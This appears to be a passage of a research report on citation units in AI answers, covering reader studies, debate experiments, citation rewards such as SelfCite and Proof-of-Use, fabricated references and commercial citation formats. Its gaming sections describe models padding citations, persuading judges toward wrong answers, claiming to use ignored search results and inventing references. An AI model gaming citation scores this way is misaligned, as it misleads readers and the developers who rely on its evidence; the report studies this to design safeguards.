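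The students opened the short excerpts in their sources a median of 20 times, about once every 30 seconds. Six clearly explored other parts of a paper, and seven looked at evidence against the claim. Short excerpts can therefore lead people to read the surrounding text if the source is easy to open, which may protect them from quotes taken out of context.

The results may differ from PaperTrail's because of the tasks as much as the interfaces. Kambhamettu and colleagues prepared all the evidence in advance, demonstrated the tools and asked participants to revise one claim, while the NASA researchers worked alone on longer texts with a slow system. The studies also measured different outcomes, as one graded the quality of the revision and the other counted edits.

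The stepwise interface was not ready for ordinary use, because its processing was too slow for a live search tool and the researchers found some of the papers by hand. Because the time was fixed at ten minutes, the study measured understanding, not speed. Kambhamettu and colleagues tested all the features together, so they can't tell whether the students benefited from the short excerpts, the contradicting evidence, the explanations or the easy access to full papers.

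## How citations are gamed at each unit

Lenient judges and hurried readers become a bigger problem when a developer trains a model on their verdicts. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, including gaming, which means raising the score or the reader's confidence without giving better evidence. Gaming doesn't require intent, since a program that picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers will also pick answers that exploit flaws in the score.

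A gamed citation can look exactly like an honest error, so the two can be told apart only across many answers. A model that misreads its sources does so about as often whatever the score rewards. Gaming increases as developers train or select harder for the score, while a separate measure of whether the sources support the claims stays level or falls. Detecting gaming therefore requires changing the reward or the amount of selection and comparing the results.

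### One false claim at four units

The invented trial report from the section on checking by program contains the sentence "The drug reduced mortality by 1.5% in adults, but not in children under 12." If a model claims that the drug reduces mortality in young children, the report contradicts the claim, but the model can still cite the report at every unit in a way that looks like support.

| Citation unit | Citation that looks like support | Sign of gaming | Countermeasure |
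|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The whole 90-page report | Nobody can point to the part that supports the claim | Require a passage, and check support there |
| Passage | The entire results section | Citations get longer but the supported share doesn't rise | Limit the length, and report it beside the score |
| Sentence | "The trial recorded mortality in children under 12 for two years." | The sentence fits the opposite claim equally well | Score support instead of shared words |
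| Verbatim quote | "The drug reduced mortality by 1.5%" | The verdict changes when the judge reads the whole sentence | Show the judge the surrounding text, and search for evidence against the claim |

For a system that games its score, the safest document to cite is a long, genuine one, because it passes any check that the source exists. An invented document can still pass. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, searched databases of papers and court decisions for references that models had written from memory. On a sample of 50, the lookups agreed with his own labels of real or fake only 46% of the time. Adding a model that searched the web raised agreement to 96%, although 44 of the 50 references were real, so accepting all of them would have scored 88%. On a second sample with more fakes, the combined check was right about 72% of the time. A system that saves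 the text it gives the model avoids this difficulty, because it can reject any source that isn't in its own records.

Padding a passage works because many precision scores count a whole passage as relevant if any part of it is. Padding can also work with single sentences if the model cites enough of them. In one test from *SelfCite*, a program always chose the longest of up to ten possible citations for each statement. Citation F1 on HotpotQA rose from 64.1 to 65.1, while the average citation across the whole benchmark grew from 83.5 to 139.8 tokens. Recall rose by 5.7 points and precision fell by 4.3. Some of the extra text supplied missing evidence, so padding is hard to tell from thoroughness unless the comparison holds length constant.

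For sentences, an experiment by Menick and colleagues shows how far shared words alone can go. They gave raters the correct answers to questions from Natural Questions, with evidence selected in four ways:

| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Answers rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| The evidence chosen by human annotators, usually a paragraph | 83.5% |
| The sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question and answer | 51.3% |
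| The first sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The answers were the same in every row, so the differences come from the evidence. Raters rejected about half of the sentences in the second row, even though those sentences would get the highest scores on a measure of shared words. Length explains part of the gap between the first and second rows, because a paragraph can contain context that a sentence lacks. Nobody trained a model to exploit word overlap here, but the result shows how much a model could gain from it without finding real support.

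A model can mislead with a quote by cutting words from it or by choosing which quote to show. A cut is easier to catch because a judge can read the missing words next to the quote in the source. Selection may leave no trace in the source. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. The quote, the sentence around it and the whole paper could all be accurate.

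### Evidence that is relevant but too weak

Some evidence is about the right subject but doesn't justify the strength of the claim. Wang and colleagues distinguish five ways a claim can go beyond its source. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the claim exaggerates | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Coffee drinkers had fewer strokes. | Coffee prevents strokes. |
| Modality (how certain something is) | The treatment may relieve pain. | The treatment relieves pain. |
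| Scope | The update fixed the fault in version 3. | The update fixed the fault in all versions. |
| Time | In 2021, admission was free. | Admission is free. |
| Number | Between 40 and 60 people attended. | Fifty people attended. |

The clinical test described earlier found the first three kinds in answers about medical guidelines. Wang and colleagues built pairs of claims for the same source, one fair and one exaggerated, to test whether judges notice the difference. Annotators rejected a pair if the stronger claim changed the subject or added an unrelated fact, so a judge couldn't succeed just by spotting a different topic. They also rejected a pair if the source supported the stronger claim, or if that claim mixed several exaggerations without a clear main one.

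As mentioned earlier, ordinary support judges failed to rate the fair claim above the exaggerated one in nearly half of the comparisons. A model trained on such verdicts would often lose nothing by exaggerating, and might gain if readers prefer confident answers. The study shows this weakness in the judges, but it doesn't show that any model has learned to exploit it.

Smaller citation units offer little protection. "The treatment may relieve pain" can be an exact, complete and relevant quote and still be too weak to support the claim that the treatment relieves pain. A better safeguard is to test the judge on pairs like this before using it in training, and to reject it if it can't distinguish the hedged statement from the stronger one.

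### When the supported answer is false

GopherCite often gave supported but false answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. To measure this, Menick and colleagues took the response to each question that the reward model scored highest out of 16. Raters judged each answer once with its quote, and once without the quote but beside the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

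| System | Plausible and supported | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher without quotes | not tested | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |

At least 37% of GopherCite's answers must therefore have passed the first test and failed the second. Quoting barely improved the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. GopherCite gave a smaller share of truthful answers than the older model, probably in part because it had learned to answer every question directly, and vague replies, though uninformative, can avoid false claims.

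The Red Bull answer shows how a quoting requirement can favor a falsehood. The system could quote the company's slogan to support "wings", but it may have had nothing to quote for a truthful denial, and a rater could reasonably decide that the slogan supported the false answer. A page about the drink's ingredients might also support a true answer about caffeine, but the system would have to interpret the question differently.

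The same thing happened when GopherCite was asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Whether quoting helped depended partly on whether someone had written a correction. For a question about how much of the brain people use, the search found an article debunking the 10% myth, so the system could quote support for the true answer.

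Raters' comments suggest that they knew some of the supported claims weren't literally true, so clearer instructions about fiction, satire and slogans might have closed part of the gap. Menick and colleagues also suggest letting a model argue from common sense when it has nothing to quote. The test shows a gap that selecting answers with the reward model could exploit. It doesn't show that selection widened the gap, because Menick and colleagues didn't report the same scores for answers chosen without the reward model.

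### When an opponent can quote back

A judge who sees only one side's quotes can't tell what that side left out. Debate addresses this by having a second model argue against the first. In the drug example, one model quotes "The drug reduced mortality by 1.5%" and its opponent quotes "but not in children under 12", so the judge can see the problem without reading the report.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Two models read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, each writing at most 150 words per round. The judge, a person or another model, couldn't see the story. A program marked each quote as verified if it matched the text exactly and unverified otherwise, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotes.

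For comparison, the researchers tested "consultancy", in which a single model argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The same program checked the model's quotes.

| What the judge had | People: correct answers | Model judges: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two possible answers | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models arguing for opposite answers | 88% | 76% |

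The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a separate model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate with two debaters but less accurate with a single consultant, because the added persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer. The consultant result is gaming by the definition used here, since selecting arguments for approval won more approval and led to worse judgments. This happened even though verified quotes were available throughout.

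Most judges saw arguments as well as quotes. In a separate comparison with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was highest when debaters could give only quotes, lower when they could also argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Free argument seems to have helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they found debates with them more natural for people to read. They didn't run this comparison with human judges, so the result may not apply to people.

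Some model judges also accepted unverified quotes even when instructed not to. The researchers revised the prompts to reduce this. A safer design would remove quotes that fail verification before they reach the judge, since invented words can still influence the judge even when they carry a warning label.

Earlier debate experiments were less encouraging. Khan and colleagues cite two 2022 papers in which Parrish and colleagues used people as debaters. According to their titles, neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Because the later experiment used models as debaters instead of people, it is hard to say why it succeeded.

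An opponent can expose selective quoting only by finding the right counter-quote. In the 2024 experiment, people most often misjudged a debate because the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes. Both debaters had the whole story, so that debater had better evidence available but failed to choose it. Finding the right quote would be harder in a large collection of documents, and Khan and colleagues leave open how well debate would work there.

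Counter-quotes also can't correct an error that every available source repeats, or show that a page that would refute a claim was never written. They do help with some negative claims. For example, a judge can provisionally accept "No US President was ever an AI researcher" if a capable opponent fails to name one. Menick and colleagues note that statistical claims need a stronger procedure. Finding the word "foam" in one article about a plant is almost no evidence about whether fewer than 30% of such articles contain it.

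### When citations earn a reward

Human verdicts are expensive, so developers look for rewards that a program can calculate. *SelfCite*, by researchers at MIT and Meta, uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model writes a statement *r* from a document *C* and cites the sentences *E*. The reward is

reward(*E*) = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The reward is high when the model is likely to write the statement after seeing only the cited sentences and unlikely to write it after seeing everything else. For example, if the statement has a probability of 0.40 with only the cited sentences and 0.05 without them, the reward is ln(0.40 / 0.05), or about 2.1. A useless citation might reverse those probabilities, giving a reward of about −2.1.

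This formula doesn't penalize length. A model that cited the whole document would usually score well, because it would keep everything needed for the first term and leave nothing for the second. The researchers therefore excluded candidates longer than 384 tokens, unless all the text came from a single sentence. During training, they also used the length balancing described earlier.

Leaving out that step produced the clearest case of learned padding among these studies. The recall, precision and F1 scores in the table are for HotpotQA.

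| Model | Average citation (tokens) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83.5 | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| Trained with length balancing | 105.7 | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 |
| Trained without length balancing | 152.9 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 |
| Trained with balancing on four times as many examples | 195.2 | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 |

Without balancing, the model learned to favor longer citations and ended up with a lower F1 than before training. The F1 scores could reveal this problem because GPT-4o calculated them separately from the training reward. Balancing did not solve the problem, because citations grew even longer when the researchers trained on more examples. They suspect the model drifted away from its training data. Whatever the cause, developers should keep measuring citation length throughout training.

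The reward also doesn't measure whether the cited text supports the claim. It measures how much the text influenced the model, and a model can be influenced by a sentence it misread. If the model turns "may relieve pain" into "relieves pain", removing the source sentence could still make the claim much less likely, so the citation would earn a high reward. Because the method changes which sentences the model cites and leaves the claim as it is, it can guard against irrelevant citations but not against exaggeration.

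*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which a model searches for evidence and then ignores what it finds. It trains a research agent, which searches in several steps before answering. After each search, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite by number the ones it used. The numbers refer to web pages for ordinary searches and to paragraphs for the other sources.

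The simplest part of the reward checks only that the format is correct, that a "yes" comes with a citation and a "no" doesn't, and that the numbers exist. An agent could earn full marks by always answering "yes" and citing the first result. A second part therefore tests whether the evidence makes a difference:

1. If the agent answered "yes", a program replaces the text of the cited results with text on an unrelated topic. The reward is the resulting fall in the probability of "yes". A fall from 0.90 to 0.20 earns 0.70, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 earns only 0.05.
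2. If the agent answered "no", the program replaces one result with invented text that looks relevant to the question. The reward is the resulting rise in the probability of "yes".

The program normally tests one randomly chosen step in each attempt. For the third part of the reward, a model judge compares the final answer with the cited evidence. During training, the emphasis gradually shifts to whether the answer is correct.

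This is mainly a safeguard, though Ma and colleagues do present evidence of the problem in a comparison agent that they trained only for correct answers and format. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool for reading web pages, but that doesn't prove that it ignored its search results. One example gives more direct evidence. When the researchers replaced the results with the single word "content", the comparison agent wrote that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent reported that the results were unhelpful. The researchers say they saw this consistently but give no rate.

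The new agent also answered more questions correctly, scoring 67.2 on HotpotQA according to a model judge, against 61.7 for the comparison agent with the same tools. This shows that the training improved answers, but it doesn't show that the agent's citations gave better support. The test replaces good evidence with unrelated text, which is much easier to detect than evidence that is relevant but too weak. The test's second step also rewards the agent for finding invented text helpful because it looks relevant. Since the test measures the "helpful" verdict, an agent could learn to change that word and still answer from memory.

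### Are fake citations a form of gaming?

If a reward counts citations without checking them, an invented reference scores the same as a real one. Naboulsi tested whether this could explain why models invent references. He registered his predictions before collecting the data, then asked 12 open models 900 questions about case law, science and medicine, without giving them a search tool. Some were base models, trained only to continue text. The others were versions of the same models after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

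The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Models | Question only | With a request for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

When asked for a longer answer, with no mention of sources, the post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of their answers, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so their low figures don't show that they were more careful. When Naboulsi added three more models, one base model behaved like the post-trained ones, fabricating in 72% of its answers when asked for citations. Some of the rise in post-trained models also comes from how he counted, because an answer with more citations is more likely to include a fake one.

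He then built a simple scorer that judged citations by their number, their format and the plausibility of their authors and journals, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred answers from a post-trained model to those from its base version 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, so he concludes that the scorer rewarded little besides quantity. The 52% is weak evidence for this, because 856 of the 904 pairs with equal numbers were ties, probably between answers that cited nothing, and the post-trained model won 38 of the other 48. No developer had used this scorer for training, so the result shows what a careless reward would favor but not whether any reward used in practice had the same effect.

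Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". If models fabricated because it was rewarded, he expected the increase to be greatest for obscure works, which exist but which a model is unlikely to remember, but it was not. Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns by imitating example answers, before the stages that optimize for preferences or rewards. Models may instead have learned to comply with requests for sources even when they had no way to find any.

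The rates are uncertain. A model judged most of the citations, and partway through the study it became more likely to call them fabricated. The study checked its judgments against only one person's labels. These problems probably don't explain the large difference between the two prompts, but identifying the cause would take an experiment in which otherwise identical models receive different rewards, one for citing sources and the other for citing sources that exist.

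## Choosing and combining units for a given use

A developer who builds on a commercial model starts with the citation format the model's maker provides. Some formats return the exact source sentence, while others return only a web address, which limits what a program can check and what a reader can see without leaving the answer. A system can also combine units by showing a short quote first and more of the source on request. How much reading this saves depends mainly on how often readers need only the quote.

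### What current products return

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a Claude feature, describes citation by sentence. Software splits each supplied document into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Claude writes only a short pointer, which the software converts into the cited text and its location, so the quoted text matches the supplied document. For a PDF, it matches the text that the software extracted, and Claude can't cite scanned pages with no extractable text. Developers can use other units by dividing the document into blocks themselves. An earlier version of the documentation explicitly guaranteed valid pointers. It also reported that the feature chose relevant quotes more often than prompting alone did, but gave no figures.

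Claude's answer is split into blocks, each with its own citations. In one sample, "the grass is green" and "the sky is blue" are separate blocks in the same sentence, so the reader can tell which source sentence supports each half. A claim can still lack a citation, and Anthropic advises developers to check for this when they extract data.

For web searches, OpenAI returns each cited page's address and title, along with start and end positions in the answer, but none of the page's text. According to its guide, the positions mark where the answer used the source, but according to its technical reference, the end position is the last character of the citation itself. A developer therefore needs to test whether the range covers the claim or only the link. For uploaded files, a citation gives the file's name and a single point in the answer rather than a range.

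Google also links parts of Gemini's answers to web pages. The response lists the pages as "grounding chunks", but each chunk in the sample contains only an address and a title. In a newer format, Google's sample program prints a line labeled "Cited text" under each link, but that text comes from Gemini's answer, not from the page. A developer who mistook it for a quote from the page would present Gemini's claim as evidence for the same claim.

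Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes how the company's Command models link a few words of the answer, such as "Emperor penguins", to a whole document supplied by the developer. The citations in the example look precise because each document is one sentence long, but citing a 90-page report supplied as one document would return the entire report. By default, the model adds citations after writing the answer. It can also cite while writing, which Cohere calls slightly less precise. The LongCite tests of GLM-4 found the opposite, but Cohere gives no figures to compare.

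| Maker | Source unit | Answer span | Does the returned text match the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A sentence, several in a row, or the developer's own block | A block of text, sometimes only one word | Yes, because software copies it |
| OpenAI (web search) | A web page | A range of characters, possibly only the link | It returns no source text |
| Google (web search) | A web page | A range of characters, a full sentence in the samples | It returns no source text |
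| Cohere | A whole supplied document | A few words | Yes, but the model doesn't choose a quote |

None of the four makers guarantees that the source supports the claim.

### Quote, passage, document

Layered citation gives the reader a short quote to read first, the surrounding passage for context, and a link to the document. The table applies this to the claim that the drug in the invented trial reduces mortality in young children. The trial report reads, "The drug reduced mortality by 1.5% in adults, but not in children under 12."

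| Layer | What it shows here | Other failures it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote: "The drug reduced mortality by 1.5%" | The quote doesn't mention children | Invented wording, a wrong figure, a claim stronger than the quote | Conditions that the model cut |
| Passage | The drug had no such effect in children under 12 | An unclear "it" or "his", a retraction in the next sentence | A definition, unit or date given many pages earlier |
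| Document | Who ran the trial, when, and with which patients | Satire or fiction, an outdated edition, the wrong source | Other trials that disagree, or an error in the report itself |

The system can also act on a support judge's separate verdicts on the quote and the passage. If only the quote seems to support the claim, the system can withhold the claim, or at least show the reader the passage straight away. If only the passage supports it, the claim needs a longer quote.

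The layers are easier to build from the smallest unit upwards. Given a sentence's location, a program can mechanically find the surrounding passage and the document. Finding which sentence in a passage supports the claim takes another model or search, which can select the wrong one.

In a guide for developers designing their own formats, OpenAI calls blocks "the best default" for most systems. It considers them easier for models than line numbers and more useful to readers than whole documents. It advises that the model should generally name the block and the developer's software should find the exact lines. The guide reports no measurements, but the advice makes sense for a model that often picks the wrong sentence. OpenAI also warns that unfamiliar formats cause errors, especially when a model does little reasoning or has a hard task.

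In the clinical test, Zhang and colleagues had the model cite both the guideline section and a quote from it. An interface could replace each pair with a small number that opens the quote, and the answer would still read as complete prose.

Products that return only web addresses provide just the last layer. To add the others, a developer has to download each page and search it for evidence after the answer is written, by which time the page may have changed.

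### A research agent that cites snippets

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, describe an open research agent that cites mainly at the passage level. It runs on a model with 8 billion parameters and works in three steps:

1. The agent plans what to look for.
2. It calls a tool. A web search returns short snippets, a paper search returns paragraphs from scientific papers, and a browser returns the text of a page. The agent can make up to ten calls, planning again between them.
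3. It writes the answer and puts each supported claim inside a tag with the ID of the supporting result.

The tag surrounds the claim, so it is clear which part of the answer the citation supports. The size of the source unit depends on the tool. Shao and colleagues want citations to be as local as possible, but a browser result can be a whole page. If the page is long, another model summarizes it first, so the citation may rest on the summary instead of the page's own words. A developer could add quotes by asking the agent for one sentence of evidence and checking it against the original page, which would also catch wording that appears only in the summary.

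An agent trained this way can inflate its citation score by copying snippets into its answer, since a copied sentence always has support. To discourage this, a model compared several of the agent's answers to the same question during training and wrote new grading criteria, including penalties for unwanted behaviors. *DR Tulu* (2025), an announcement from Ai2, the research institute that released the agent, lists copying, padding and excessive citation among these behaviors. Word-for-word quotes were the quickest evidence to check in the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, but a research report made only of copied text would not combine what its sources say.

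On questions about scientific literature, the version of DR Tulu released in November 2025 had a citation precision of 90.6 and a recall of 76.1. It seems to have cited irrelevant snippets less often than it left claims without full support. Shao and colleagues also tested a later version on 47 questions about genetic diseases. They checked DR Tulu's claims against its snippets, but for systems that returned only web addresses, they checked claims against the full pages. A whole page contains more text that might support a claim, so the test was probably stricter for DR Tulu. DR Tulu was still competitive with much larger commercial systems on this measure, though the best of them gave more correct answers.

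### How much the reader has to read

A simple formula can compare citation units. It assumes that a reader starts with the cited text and reads a longer fallback text only if the cited text isn't enough:

expected reading per claim = unit length + (1 − *p*) × fallback length

Here *p* is the chance that the unit suffices. The example below is illustrative and uses a 600-word fallback. The values of *p* for the two quotes are the rounded supported shares of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini in the clinical test. The other numbers are assumptions.

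| First thing the reader sees | Chance that it suffices | Expected reading (words) |
|---|---|---|
| 20-word quote | 37% | 20 + 0.63 × 600 = 398 |
| 20-word quote | 78% | 20 + 0.22 × 600 = 152 |
| 120-word passage | 75% | 120 + 0.25 × 600 = 270 |

With a 600-word fallback, the quote beats the passage if it suffices more than about 58% of the time. Because the quote is 100 words shorter, it can suffice up to about 17 percentage points (100 / 600) less often than the passage and still be the better choice. With a 6,000-word fallback, this margin shrinks to less than 2 points, and the quote would have to suffice at least 73% of the time. The longer the fallback, the more the completeness of the evidence matters relative to its brevity.

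Even the weaker quote is worth including if readers can go from it to a passage before the fallback. Suppose the 120-word passage contains the quote and suffices 75% of the time. All readers see the 20-word quote, 63% read the other 100 words of the passage, and 25% need the 600-word fallback. On average, they read 20 + 63 + 150 = 233 words, compared with 270 if they start with the whole passage and 398 if they go straight from the quote to the fallback.

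The formula assumes that readers notice when the evidence is incomplete. If they missed half of the gaps in the weaker quotes, expected reading would fall from 398 words to 209, which would be an improvement under the formula, but they would accept nearly a third of the claims on incomplete evidence. This is a real risk, since highlighting made students accept more wrong answers in the HoT experiment.

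The formula also leaves out several other things:

- **Time.** Readers skim long texts, so halving the words doesn't halve the time. Opening a source and finding one's place also takes time.
- **Scattered evidence.** The unit length has to include everything cited for the claim. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, claims with 8 to 15 single-sentence citations had about nine on average, and only 30% to 39% of those sentences were relevant.
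- **Shared evidence.** If four claims rest on the same 120-word passage, the reader needs to read it only once, which comes to 30 words per claim.
- **False claims.** The fallback may not settle the question, and a reader may have to search much further to be sure that nothing supports a claim.
- **The cost of errors and of the system.** A missed error matters more in a prescription than in a quiz. Smaller units can also require more model calls or make a system decline more questions.

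### A clinical guideline answer

Quotes suit answers about guidelines because small differences in wording matter, such as whether clinicians "may" or "should" offer a treatment. But by the formula, a short quote alone is a poor choice for a model that often leaves out part of the evidence. In the clinical test, Claude Opus 5 gave about 46 words of quotes per cited claim. If those quotes have a 37% chance of sufficing and the reader otherwise goes on to a 600-word fallback, the expected reading is about 424 words.

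Adding one more quote per claim would bring the quoted text to about 74 words. If the evidence were then sufficient 85% of the time, as it was after a second search in that test, expected reading would fall to about 164 words. Completing the evidence would save the reader far more than shortening it. The 85% is uncertain, as explained earlier, so a developer should measure it on real questions.

The passage should be open beside the quote from the start, even though this adds reading, because the clause after the quote may exclude the patient. The document link should show the guideline's edition and date. The clinician should never see a quote that fails the exact-match check.

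### A summary of a long report

A summary sentence may condense several paragraphs, so a short quote will seldom support all of it. Suppose a 20-word quote is enough 20% of the time, a 350-word block is enough 80% of the time, and readers otherwise have to go on to a 3,000-word chapter. They would then read an average of 2,420 words with the quote and 950 with the block. Neighboring summary sentences may also share a block, which reduces the reading further. A short quote can support a figure, name or date, so each of these can have its own quote inside the block.

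*L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 11 tasks with long texts, varies its chunk size by task. The size is 128 (presumably tokens) for summaries and for questions about several documents, and 256 for questions about one document. Tang and colleagues reason that a summary draws on many places, so small chunks let the model cite more of them, while the answer to a question about one document is usually in one place, which a large chunk keeps whole. Another part of the paper gives the opposite rule, but the listed sizes follow this one.

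The Johns Hopkins study of chunk sizes found that summaries of government reports scored best with chunks of 16 sentences. L-CiteEval uses reports from the same collection, so the type of document doesn't explain why the two papers differ. The difference seems to be between whole summaries and their individual sentences. Tang and colleagues say that a whole summary draws on places throughout a report, while the Johns Hopkins researchers explain their result by suggesting that each sentence may rest on one long continuous block.

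Tang and colleagues also chose their sizes in advance without comparing them, so their choice isn't evidence that small chunks work better. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. A 128-token chunk holds about four sentences, and in the Johns Hopkins results for Llama 70B shown earlier, chunks of that size scored only about 8% lower on these summaries than 16-sentence chunks. The scoring rule's leniency towards large chunks may account for some of that gap. For HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles, the chunk size chosen in both papers is about four sentences.

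A practical compromise is to number paragraphs and let the model cite either one paragraph or a range, so that it can cite a long block for one sentence of its answer and distant paragraphs for another. The developer can also test several citation sizes on sample questions. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, a size chosen for each task on half of the questions scored 16% to 30% higher than single sentences on the other half.

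### A question that joins two sources

In the earlier book example, the claim that the second edition is 40 pages longer than the first needs quotes from two catalog entries, one for each page count. If each quote is enough to support its page count 78% of the time, and the failures are independent, both are enough only 61% of the time. If each is enough 37% of the time, both are enough 14% of the time.

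With the earlier illustrative numbers, the expected reading doubles to 304 words for two of the better quotes and 540 for two passages. Quotes still require less reading above the 58% threshold, but the reader could miss a gap in either one. Smaller units help here because they can bring together distant facts without the text between them. Each quote still needs enough context to show which edition it describes.

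The answer should state the two page counts separately, each with its own citation, and then give the difference as a calculation that a program can check. Anthropic's and Cohere's formats suit this kind of answer because they can attach a source to each part of a sentence. If one quote can't be verified, the system can keep the supported page count and withhold the difference.
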